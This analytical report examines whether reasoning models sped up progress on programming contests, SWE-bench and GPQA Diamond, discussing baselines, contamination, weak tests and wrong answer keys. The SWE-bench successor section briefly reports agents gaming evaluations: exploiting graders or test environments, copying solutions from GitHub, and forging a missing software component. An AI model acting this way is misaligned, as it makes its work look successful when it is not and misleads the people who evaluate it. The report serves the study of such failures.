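### Hand-built strategies and learned ones

OpenAI's 2025 paper examined whether a model needs a strategy written by engineers to do well in contests, or can learn one. The main test was the 2024 IOI. At the IOI, high-school students compete individually, with three problems on each of two days (*FAIR*, 2025). Each problem is divided into subtasks that earn partial credit.

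For o1-ioi, OpenAI took o1, continued its reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and built a procedure around it:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote random test inputs, and the procedure grouped together programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
3. A learned scoring function rated the programs, with penalties for failing tests. OpenAI tuned the size of the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
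4. The procedure submitted up to 50 programs per problem, beginning with the hardest subtasks.

With this selection procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points in the live contest, around the middle of the human field. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points, so the procedure added 57. It helped more on Codeforces, where o1-ioi's rating was 1807 without it, 2092 when OpenAI only rejected programs that failed the example tests, and 2214 with the full procedure.

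o3 received each olympiad problem in one piece. OpenAI drew 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal line of about 360. OpenAI ran this test after the olympiad, using a later version of o3 than the one it had rated on Codeforces, though it reports that the model's training data ended before the contest.

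OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning could replace strategies designed by people. The results support this for o1-ioi's procedure, which o3 beat without subtasks, grouping or tuned penalties. But o3's Codeforces rating still comes from 1,162 attempts per problem, which a learned scoring function ranked before OpenAI submitted up to ten. On one problem with a difficulty rating of 2600, only six of the 1,162 attempts were correct. Ten picked at random would have had about a 5% chance of including a correct one, but with the ranking, o3 solved the problem on its second submission.

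Strategies designed by engineers also continued to raise scores after o3. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models trained for programming contests. The smaller one scored 130 on the 2025 IOI problems before this training and 291 after it. GenCorrect, a procedure that generates, tests and revises solutions over several rounds, added another 177 points, bringing the score to 468. That gain was slightly larger than the 161 points from training.

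### From the middle of the field to first place

| Contest | System | Result | Gold line |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 213 points | about 360 |
| IOI 2024, run afterwards | o3 | 395.64 points | about 360 |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning system | sixth against 330 people | 438.3 |
| IOI 2026 | larger Nemotron system | 535.4 points | 361.12 |

OpenAI won gold in 2025, one year after o1-ioi's middling result, and said it had not trained the system specially for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. In 2026 the Nemotron system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It outscored the best human, who got 498.27 of the 600 points. Ginsburg believes no AI system had done this at an IOI before.

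The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main programming contest for universities. Teams of three share one computer and have five hours to solve 8 to 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 finals, with the same problems and time limit as the students. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model took nine submissions to solve the last one, which no human team solved.

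These results can't be converted into years. The earliest IOI score came from a reasoning model, so both contests are entered as "no trend available". The IOI's gold-medal cutoff also moved by almost 80 points between 2024 and 2025, which makes raw scores from different years hard to compare.

### Lower ratings in independent tests

Quan and colleagues at Alibaba submitted each model's programs to Codeforces, which checked them against its hidden tests. They allowed eight attempts per problem. GPT-4o's rating was 668, which is 140 points below OpenAI's figure for an earlier version of the model. The best chat model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 710, and o1-mini reached 1578.

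In these results, o1-mini, the small version of o1, rated 910 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI had measured a gap of 865 points between GPT-4o and the full o1. The two laboratories used different contests and rating formulas, and the ratings here are lower than OpenAI's, but the gap between chat models and reasoning models is about the same. At the general models' earlier rate of improvement, a gain of 910 points would have taken about two and a half years.

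Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, were more sceptical. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI, the ICPC and similar contests before solutions appeared online, and had olympiad medallists classify them. A problem's difficulty is the rating at which a contestant has an even chance of solving it. Problems rated up to 2000 are "easy", those above 2000 and up to 3000 are "medium", and those above 3000 are "hard". Each model got one attempt at each problem and no tools.

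| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |
| GPT-4.5 | 26.8% | 0% | 0% | 881 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o4-mini, high setting | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |

Reports at the time gave o4-mini a rating above 2700 when it could use tools such as a terminal. A contestant rated 2700 would beat one rated 2116 about 29 times out of 30.

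The zeros in the "hard" column add little information beyond the ratings, although they drew the most attention. If the formula for the chance of beating an opponent also applies to problems, a contestant rated 2116 has only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 3000, and less on anything harder, so a score of zero is to be expected.

OpenAI's results for o3 show how much the number of attempts matters. The 12 contests included 22 problems with difficulty above 3000, and o3 solved three of them (14%) after ranking its 1,162 attempts. A single attempt at these problems succeeded about 1.3% of the time on average. Giving both models the same number of attempts removes most of the apparent contradiction between a near-champion model and one that fails every hard problem.

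Zheng and colleagues found that models did well on problems that call for standard techniques or long, systematic derivations. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on problems that depend on a single observation, such as working out who wins a game, and reasoning models had a smaller advantage over chat models on these problems. o4-mini's rating also dropped to about 1500 on interactive problems, where the program must exchange messages with the judge. OpenAI had left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, which may have raised o3's rating slightly.

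Models did better in a third test from June 2025. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) ran them on past contests and found that the best scored high enough for a silver medal at the IOI and gold at the ICPC finals. Partial credit at the IOI probably helped, since a model can earn points without fully solving a hard problem. Models may also have seen the older problems in training, a risk that *LiveCodeBench Pro* was designed to reduce.

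### Hard problems in 2026

By 2026 the best models were solving problems that almost no human contestant can solve. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page of collected scores on LLM Stats, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rating of 2887. That rating implies about a one-in-three chance of solving a problem of difficulty 3000, while o4-mini had almost no chance at that level.

If the test conditions were the same, the best rating rose by about 770 points in the year or so after o4-mini. That is more than twice the rate at which general models improved before o1, which suggests a lasting increase in the rate of improvement rather than a single jump. But the evidence is thin, because it rests on one figure from a secondary source, and a difference in the number of attempts or the tools allowed could account for much of the rise.

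Live contests give firmer evidence of the level models have reached. In July 2026 an OpenAI system entered the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI-sponsored Japanese contest for the world's best competitive programmers. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The year before, OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to compete in that division.

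The system had no internet access and needed about three hours for one of the hardest problems. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software to increase its computation. He thought his team couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier. According to The Decoder, the system finished with 8,300 points and the best human with 4,300.

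An informal trial in November tested public models on a kind of problem that had been their weakness. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a two-player game from a Codeforces Division 1 contest held five days earlier. Only one of the 519 contestants had solved it, in the 110th minute of a two-hour contest that also included other problems. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after twelve and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after fifteen and a half. Both had found the key observation, which is to compare the size of the two players' largest pieces first and then how many pieces of that size each player has.

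The testers checked the two programs against a slow but reliable solution on 10,000 small cases and found no errors. The programs also agreed with each other on six large cases, for which the testers had no reference answers. Nobody submitted the programs to Codeforces, so they weren't run on the site's own tests or under its time limits. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no program in the first run. It tried to check its idea by writing a brute-force solution, but the testers had turned its tools off.

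## Did SWE-bench scores break their trend or continue it?

SWE-bench scores mostly continued their earlier trend. The record was already rising fast when o1-preview came out, and in October 2024 a chat model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about as well as the full o1. In December 2024, o3 was 0.1 to 1.2 years ahead of the trend, but much of that lead disappeared over the following year. However, the earlier trend covers only a few months, and much of the improvement in that period came from better software around the models.

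### A bug report, a codebase and hidden tests

One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1) because it used a variable before giving it a value. The model has to find and fix the fault in the library's code, and a hidden test runs the function on the same expression. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average codebase in the benchmark has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and that the original programmers' fixes changed an average of 33 lines.

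In the first experiments, the model couldn't explore the code. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue report, and the model had to write its fix in a single reply. The search could supply up to 27,000 tokens of code, but it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 scored highest, at 1.96%, and reached 4.8% when given the right files. An agent program removes these limits by letting the model run commands, open files and try out a fix before submitting it.

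Scores also depend on the set of tasks. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks from the full set, and it rejected 68% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified with the same agent program. A graph that switches from the full set to Verified in August 2024 therefore shows the score doubling even though the model hasn't changed.

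| Date | System | Full set | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, no agent program | 1.96% | not yet published |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 in SWE-agent | 12.5% | 22.4%, scored later |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in Agentless | 16% | 33.2% |
| August 2024 | Best agent on the leaderboard | 20% | not given |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | not given | 49% |
| December 2024 | o3, as announced | not given | about 72% |
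| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | not given | 80.9% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos | not given | 93.9% |

The SWE-bench team dates SWE-agent, its own agent program, to March 2024. Devin, a commercial coding agent, appeared that spring with a score of about 14%. The source for the 2026 figure is *From 80% to 93.9%*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio.

### At most about a year ahead

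Only Claude 2's score dates from before 2024, so the pre-o1 baseline has to serve. The later records are on Verified, which leaves two earlier scores to compare them with: 22.4% in March 2024 and 33.2% in August. The record rose by 10.8 points in those five months, or 25.9 points a year, and by 1.30 a year in log-odds. For o3 the calculation is:

(72 − 33.2) ÷ 25.9 − 0.33 = 1.2 years

But GPT-4o's 33.2% may not have been the record. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49%, it gave the best earlier score as 45%. If another developer's agent had already reached 45% in August, the earlier rate was twice as high and there was less left to gain.

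| New record | Years ahead if the August record was 33.2% (points / log-odds) | Years ahead if it was 45% (points / log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.4 / 0.3 | −0.1 / −0.1 |
| o3, December 2024 | 1.2 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 0.6 / 0.4 | −0.6 / −0.6 |

If o3 is dated by its release in April 2025, its figures fall by another four months. The negative values for Claude Opus 4.5 are less informative than they look, because a record score rising 54 points a year would have passed 100% by September 2025. The baseline also covers only five months. Even so, o3's lead is small from either starting point.

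### The steady rise of Claude

The best evidence that SWE-bench scores continued their trend is the scores of Anthropic's models. Anthropic ran its 2024 models in the same simple agent program, which gave them a short prompt, one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects the later models' scores from Anthropic's announcements.

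| Model | Released | Verified | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 22% | −1.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33% | −0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 49% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 63.7% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 1.44 |

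The first three are chat models, and the others can also reason at length. The score rose by 27 points (1.23 in log-odds) in the seven months to October 2024, and by 24 points (1.02) in the next seven. The switch to reasoning models had no visible effect on the rate, but Anthropic changed its test set-up with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could hide a modest effect.

After May 2025 the rise slowed to 0.46 in six months, but this may only reflect the benchmark's ceiling. If flawed tasks limit a perfect solver to 84%, the same two scores represent a gain of 1.40, which means progress sped up. The scores after mid-2025 aren't enough to determine whether progress slowed or sped up.

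There is a good argument that reasoning models did break the trend: scores may have kept rising after October 2024 only because developers applied the same reinforcement learning to programming. Bug fixing suits this training because tests can grade each attempt. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes three collections that together supply tens of thousands of such tasks for training. OpenAI's results are also consistent with this explanation. o1 only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 49%, and o3, which had more reinforcement learning, scored about 23 points higher.

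This reply is probably right about where the later gains came from, although developers publish too little about their training to confirm it. But it doesn't show that the gains came faster. If agent programs supplied most of the progress in early 2024 and reinforcement learning took over as those gains ran out, scores would follow much the same trend throughout. The reply is still a reason not to assume that the trend would have continued without reasoning training.

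Long reasoning before each answer also seems to matter less here than in mathematics. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 on Verified without extended thinking, the setting that lets it reason at length. It still came within half a point of GPT-5's 74.9%. This is probably because a model in an agent program can run its code, see the error and try again, which gives it many of the chances to correct itself that long reasoning would provide. Anthropic noticed that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions, sometimes over more than 100 steps.

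### Better models or better agent programs?

Most of the early progress came from agent programs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% on the full set when it had to write a fix from retrieved files and 12.47% in SWE-agent, a gain of 2.37 in log-odds. The record rose by 2.53 in total from Claude 2 to the best agent of August 2024. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the program around it.

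A trend for models alone would therefore have been slower. Without an agent program, the best score on the full set rose from 1.97% for Claude 2 to 3.79% for Claude 3 Opus, which was released five months after the benchmark. That is a rise of 1.6 a year in log-odds, close to the rate on MATH before 2023. Measured against this SWE-bench trend, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is worth about 0.7 extra years. This estimate is rough because both early scores are so near zero, but it falls within the range from the other baselines.

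The choice of agent program still affected SWE-bench rankings at the end of 2024. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) examined the Verified leaderboard that December, when several of the top systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open-source agent OpenHands ranked third with that model, while Anthropic's own entry with the same model ranked ninth.

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported a score of 65% on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a program of only about 100 lines of Python. That is almost twice what GPT-4o had scored a year earlier with the best program OpenAI tried, so better models must account for most of the rise. More elaborate systems still scored somewhat higher. The best score among all 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard up to 18 September 2025 was 76.8% (Martinez and Franch, 2026, *What's in a Benchmark?*).

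*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful comparison, which ran three open models in three agent programs on the same 642 tasks. The choice of program changed two models' scores by less than two points and the score of the weakest, Inkling, by 7.5. It accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. All three models scored fairly close to the maximum, which left little room for the choice of program or model to matter, so the result can't be applied to 2024.

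Other parts of a test set-up can still shift scores. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its agent program, test environments and token limits together. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models performed significantly better when retested. Comparing scores from before and after that month would overstate the models' progress, because some of the gain would come from the upgrade.

### Leaked solutions and weak tests

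Passing the tests doesn't always mean that the model found a correct fix. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually checked 251 fixes from SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed all the tests. In 82 cases, the bug report or the comments below it contained the solution. In another 78, the fix was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but the tests were too weak to detect the problem.

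That leaves 91 sound fixes out of 2,294 tasks, which cuts the score from 12.47% to 3.97%. A small part of the drop occurred because the researchers could confirm only 251 of the 286 passes counted in the published score. On Verified, the same system's score fell from 22.4% to 10.0%. OpenAI's screening had looked for vague descriptions and for tests that reject good solutions, so it didn't remove tasks with the answer in the text.

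Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) explain in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark accepts some bad fixes because it runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the bug. A fix can therefore break another part of the software and still pass.

These faults probably inflated the early scores more than the later ones, because tasks with a printed solution are among the easiest and a weak system will solve them first. If so, the real rise from spring 2024 was larger than the published one. The effect on the number of years is unclear, since the earlier rate would also change.

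### Memorised repositories

Memorisation would have the opposite effect, raising the scores of newer models that have seen more of the material. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested for it by disguising the codebases. Their program reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the lines near the bug as equivalent code. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The bugs and the tests stayed the same.

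| Model | Verified, original | Verified, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Most of the drop in performance came from changing the names, with almost none from rewording the reports. On one Django bug, the model found the same fix in both versions but needed 217 steps in the altered version, compared with 37 in the original, and spent most of them finding where things were in the code.

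The disguise might simply make the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to 110 tasks that postdate GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% with and without it. This is only weak evidence for memorisation, because the score amounts to 19 solved tasks, and so small a sample could easily hide a real drop of a few points. Even if familiar code accounted for 14 points of o3's score and none of GPT-4o's, o3 would still have scored 58%, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

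OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, and its engineers had traced many of the remaining failures to faulty tasks. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task, over up to 15 turns, to check for memorized details. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description, the new code and the correct line numbers from a task's identification number alone.

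Claude Mythos scored 93.9% after that decision. If OpenAI was right that 82 of the 500 tasks have serious flaws, Mythos must have solved at least 50 of them. It may have memorized details that the hidden tests require, or inferred them from the surrounding code. Some of the flawed tasks may also be more solvable than the engineers thought. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

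### SWE-Bench Pro and other successors

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI, a data company, had released in September 2025. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. To limit leakage into training data, Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse and drew another 276 tasks from private code bought from start-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on the public tasks, at 43.6%, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on the private ones, at 17.8%.

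The private code can be used to check whether memorisation produced the gains on Verified. GPT-4o solved 3.6% of the private tasks, which puts it 1.76 log-odds below Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 1.77 on Verified. The match is partly luck, since 3.6% is only ten tasks and the Verified scores come from different agent programs. But if memorised fixes had produced much of Claude Opus 4.1's lead on Verified, the gap should have been clearly smaller on code absent from its training data.

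SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks soon had the same problems as Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% figure is a poor baseline because several models scored above 40% in Deng and colleagues' main results. It was probably lower because of tighter limits on each attempt. After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

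Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. They also cut off internet access after finding that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351 tasks. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software component forged one instead, so the researchers now grade every fix in a fresh copy of the system. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the repaired tasks (99.4%). The benchmark had gone from difficult to saturated in about a year, but the corrections make it impossible to tell how much of the rise in scores was progress. Memorisation may still raise scores, because the original fixes were public before the models were trained.

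Newer tests have lower scores, partly because their developers chose the tasks to be hard:

- *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, on which an attempt uses 27 million tokens on average. In June the leading agents solved fewer than 30%, and in 13.8% of attempts the agent tried to get round the intended work by exploiting the grader or the test environment.
- Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private company code for work such as billing and tax calculations. The best agent, with Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% in September, but there are only ten tasks.
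- Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, collected requests that working engineers had written for large, unfamiliar codebases, and chose a final set of 100 that current models found difficult. In November Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit.

None of the three has scores from before o1-preview, so each gets the entry "no trend available".

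## What happened on graduate-level science questions?

Reasoning models raised the best score on GPQA Diamond from 59% to 77% in September 2024 and to about 88% that December. Chat models had been improving almost as fast, so these gains equal a few months of extra progress under most baselines and about a year at most. But the earlier trend is short, and its slope depends heavily on the date assigned to GPT-4's score. Since late 2025 the best scores have been above 90%, where errors in the answer key and the small number of questions make further progress hard to measure.

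### Questions that two experts had to get right

Specialists wrote the questions in the full GPQA set, and two other experts in the same field and several people from outside it tried each one. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the 198-question Diamond subset includes a question only if both experts got it right and most of the outsiders got it wrong. The outsiders averaged more than 30 minutes per question and could search the web, but they scored only 34% on the full set, not far above chance.

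Human expert scores vary with the experts and the questions. Experts scored 65% on the full GPQA set, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in hindsight. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* mistakenly gives the 65% as the expert score on Diamond. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* puts expert scores on Diamond at 60–80%.

The original experts can't provide a fair score for Diamond, because a question was included only if they had answered it correctly. OpenAI recruited a new group of people with doctorates, who scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress, so OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat human experts on the test. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a majority vote, had come within three points of the same group's score that June, and an expert at the top of the range of expert scores Anthropic gave would have beaten o1. Any rising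 trend eventually passes the human score, so o1 passing it isn't evidence that the trend changed.

### From 36% to 96% in three years

The last column gives log-odds corrected for guessing, with the ceiling left at 100%.

| Date | Model | Score | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 35.7% | −1.79 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | −0.67 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 53.6% | −0.48 |
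| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | −0.17 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 73.3% | 0.59 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | 0.83 |
| December 2024 | o3, as announced | 87.7% | 1.63 |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | 83.3% | 1.25 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | 2.31 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | 2.52 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 2.96 |

The chat models' scores come from Anthropic's Claude 3 report and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives GPT-4 39% instead of 35.7%. The lower figure is more comparable to the later chat models' scores because it comes from the same kind of prompt, in which the model writes out its steps without worked examples. Starting from 39% would raise the results below by up to 0.3 years.

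o3 has two scores here, as it does on FrontierMath. CometAPI's *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o4-mini* (2025), an article by a company that sells access to AI models, gives 87.7%, while the technology news site Beebom gives 83.3%. Both were writing about the April 2025 release, but the higher figure almost certainly comes from OpenAI's announcement in December. The scores for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro are OpenAI's own, as collected by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. GPT-6 Astra's is from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests.

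### How far ahead of the trend were o1 and o3?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both have scores from 2023, but the GPQA paper published them together, so they count as one frontier score. GPQA Diamond is therefore too young for the pre-2024 baseline, and the pre-o1 baseline has to serve. The record rose by 23.7 points in the seven months from GPT-4's score to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, or 40.6 points a year. In corrected log-odds it rose by 2.79 a year. o1 arrived three months later:

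percentage points: (77.3 − 59.4) ÷ 40.6 − 0.25 = 0.2 years

log-odds: (0.83 + 0.17) ÷ 2.79 − 0.25 = 0.1 years

By this estimate, o1's score came a month or two earlier than the trend predicted. But the estimate dates GPT-4's score to November 2023, when GPQA came out, although the model had had the ability GPQA measured since its release in March. Counting from GPT-4's release spreads the same gain over 15 months and cuts the earlier rate by more than half, to 19.0 points or 1.30 in log-odds a year. The trend could also start with Claude 3 Opus, leaving out GPT-4, but that baseline would cover only three months.

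| Baseline starts with | o1 (points / log-odds) | o3 as announced (points / log-odds) | o3 as released (points / log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score, November 2023 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | −0.2 / −0.3 |
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 | −0.2 / −0.1 |

All figures are in years of progress. Switching between percentage points and log-odds changes them by at most 0.2 years and doesn't change the conclusion, but using a different date for GPT-4 changes them by up to 0.8 years.

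The release date is probably the fairer choice, since the later models' scores came out at about the same time as the models. Using it puts o1 about half a year ahead of the trend and o3 between a few months and a year ahead, depending on the version. These gains are real but too small to call a clear break from a trend based on four chat models. Progress had also sped up before o1. Claude 3 Opus beat the year-old GPT-4 by 14.7 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet added another nine in three months.

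The correction for guessing matters more than the choice between the two scales. GPT-4's score was only 11 points above the guessing level. Without the correction, o1 would be 0.3 years ahead and o3 would be 0.5 years ahead in the first row.

### Where o1 gained

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which scored 50.6% in OpenAI's tests, three points less than in the table of records. The gain was 26.7 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already made a third of that gain by June, so a reader who sees only OpenAI's chart will overestimate how much o1 raised the record.

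The announcement also gives scores by subject. It doesn't give the number of questions in each, but the subject scores average out to the overall scores if the subjects have 19, 93 and 86 questions.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | about 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| Chemistry | about 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Physics | about 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |

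More than half of the 53 extra correct answers were in physics. Many physics questions take several steps of calculation, much like the contest mathematics the model practised on, while biology questions probably depend more on knowing the relevant facts. The biology gain is just one or two questions, though, so it could easily be larger or smaller on a different set.

A chat model could have closed part of the gap with more computation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 59.4% to 67.2% when Anthropic put five worked examples in the prompt and took a majority vote among 32 answers, which closed more than two-fifths of the gap between its single-attempt score and o1's. Some of that gain came from the examples. They alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 50.4% to 53.3%, and adding the vote raised it to 59.5%.

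Voting did little to raise GPT-4o's score on AIME, but GPQA Diamond questions have only four options, so a model that picks the right answer only slightly more often than any other will usually get it in a vote. Some of o1's gain there may therefore have come from more reliably answering questions that chat models could already get right some of the time.

### Wrong keys and the ceiling

Requiring two experts to reach the same answer removes most errors from the answer key, but some remain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, check a worked solution to each of the 198 questions. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, one of the original GPQA experts had also doubted the answer.

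If all seven keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. The true number of wrong keys could be lower, because a specialist who disagrees with a key may be mistaken. It could also be higher, because the specialists started from the author's explanation. Accepting a plausible argument is easier than finding its error, so they may have passed some wrong keys.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys without asking any experts. They collected answers from 114 models and modelled the chance that a given model matches the key on a given question as

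chance = c + (d − c) × S(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates models, and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The value c is the chance for a very weak model, and d is the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often and the first version fits better. When the second fits better, stronger models are moving away from the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

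Across the seven benchmarks Land and Bikel checked, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the questions flagged in this way to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. On GPQA Diamond, the method flagged six of the 165 questions it could use. Land and Bikel couldn't judge these without specialists, so they assumed all six were false alarms. That assumption is reasonable, because GPQA's wrong options were written to look tempting, and strong models could choose the same one. Five of the six also ranked below the 200 most suspicious questions, where the method is less accurate.

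Some of the six questions still look doubtful on their merits. One is more about good practice than fact. It asks what a drug researcher should do before simulating how Xantheraquin, an invented molecule that can take several forms, binds to its target. The correct response according to the answer key is to combine computer predictions with early laboratory tests. The models that disagreed mostly chose to analyse every form and give priority to the most promising.

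| Questions assumed faulty | Number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel's six | 6 | 97.0% |
| Recchia and colleagues' seven | 7 | 96.5% |
| Both lists, if no question is on both | 13 | 93.4% |

These audits give a ceiling of roughly 93% to 97%, or higher if some of the suspect answer keys are right. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3%, about 191 correct answers, makes the lower end unlikely. If 13 keys were wrong, the model would have had to give the same wrong answer as the key on at least six of those questions, whereas luck might account for three.

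Memorising the answer key could account for the rest. Land and Bikel treat agreement with wrong labels as a warning sign of this on other benchmarks. There, one model that scores other models' answers matched 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They couldn't tell whether the model had seen the answers or had only been tuned too closely to that kind of test.

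Setting the ceiling at 96.5% instead of 100% barely affects the results for o1 and o3, changing the log-odds figures in the first row of the baseline table by less than 0.1 years. The ceiling matters much more for progress since then. From o3's announcement to GPT-6 Astra, corrected log-odds rose by 0.7 a year if the ceiling is 100% and by 2.1 a year if it is 96.5%. The rate from GPT-4's release to o1 was 1.30 a year, so progress slowed by almost half under the first ceiling and sped up considerably under the second. GPQA Diamond scores therefore don't establish whether reasoning models brought a lasting change in the rate.

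### What a one-point lead is worth

Even with perfect keys, 198 questions are a small sample of graduate-level science. For a score near 90%, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 198) = 2.1 percentage points

A model that scores 90% on these questions could plausibly score from 86% to 94% on a much larger set of the same kind, based on a 95% interval. Averaging many runs reduces the luck of individual attempts but doesn't narrow this interval, because the questions stay the same.

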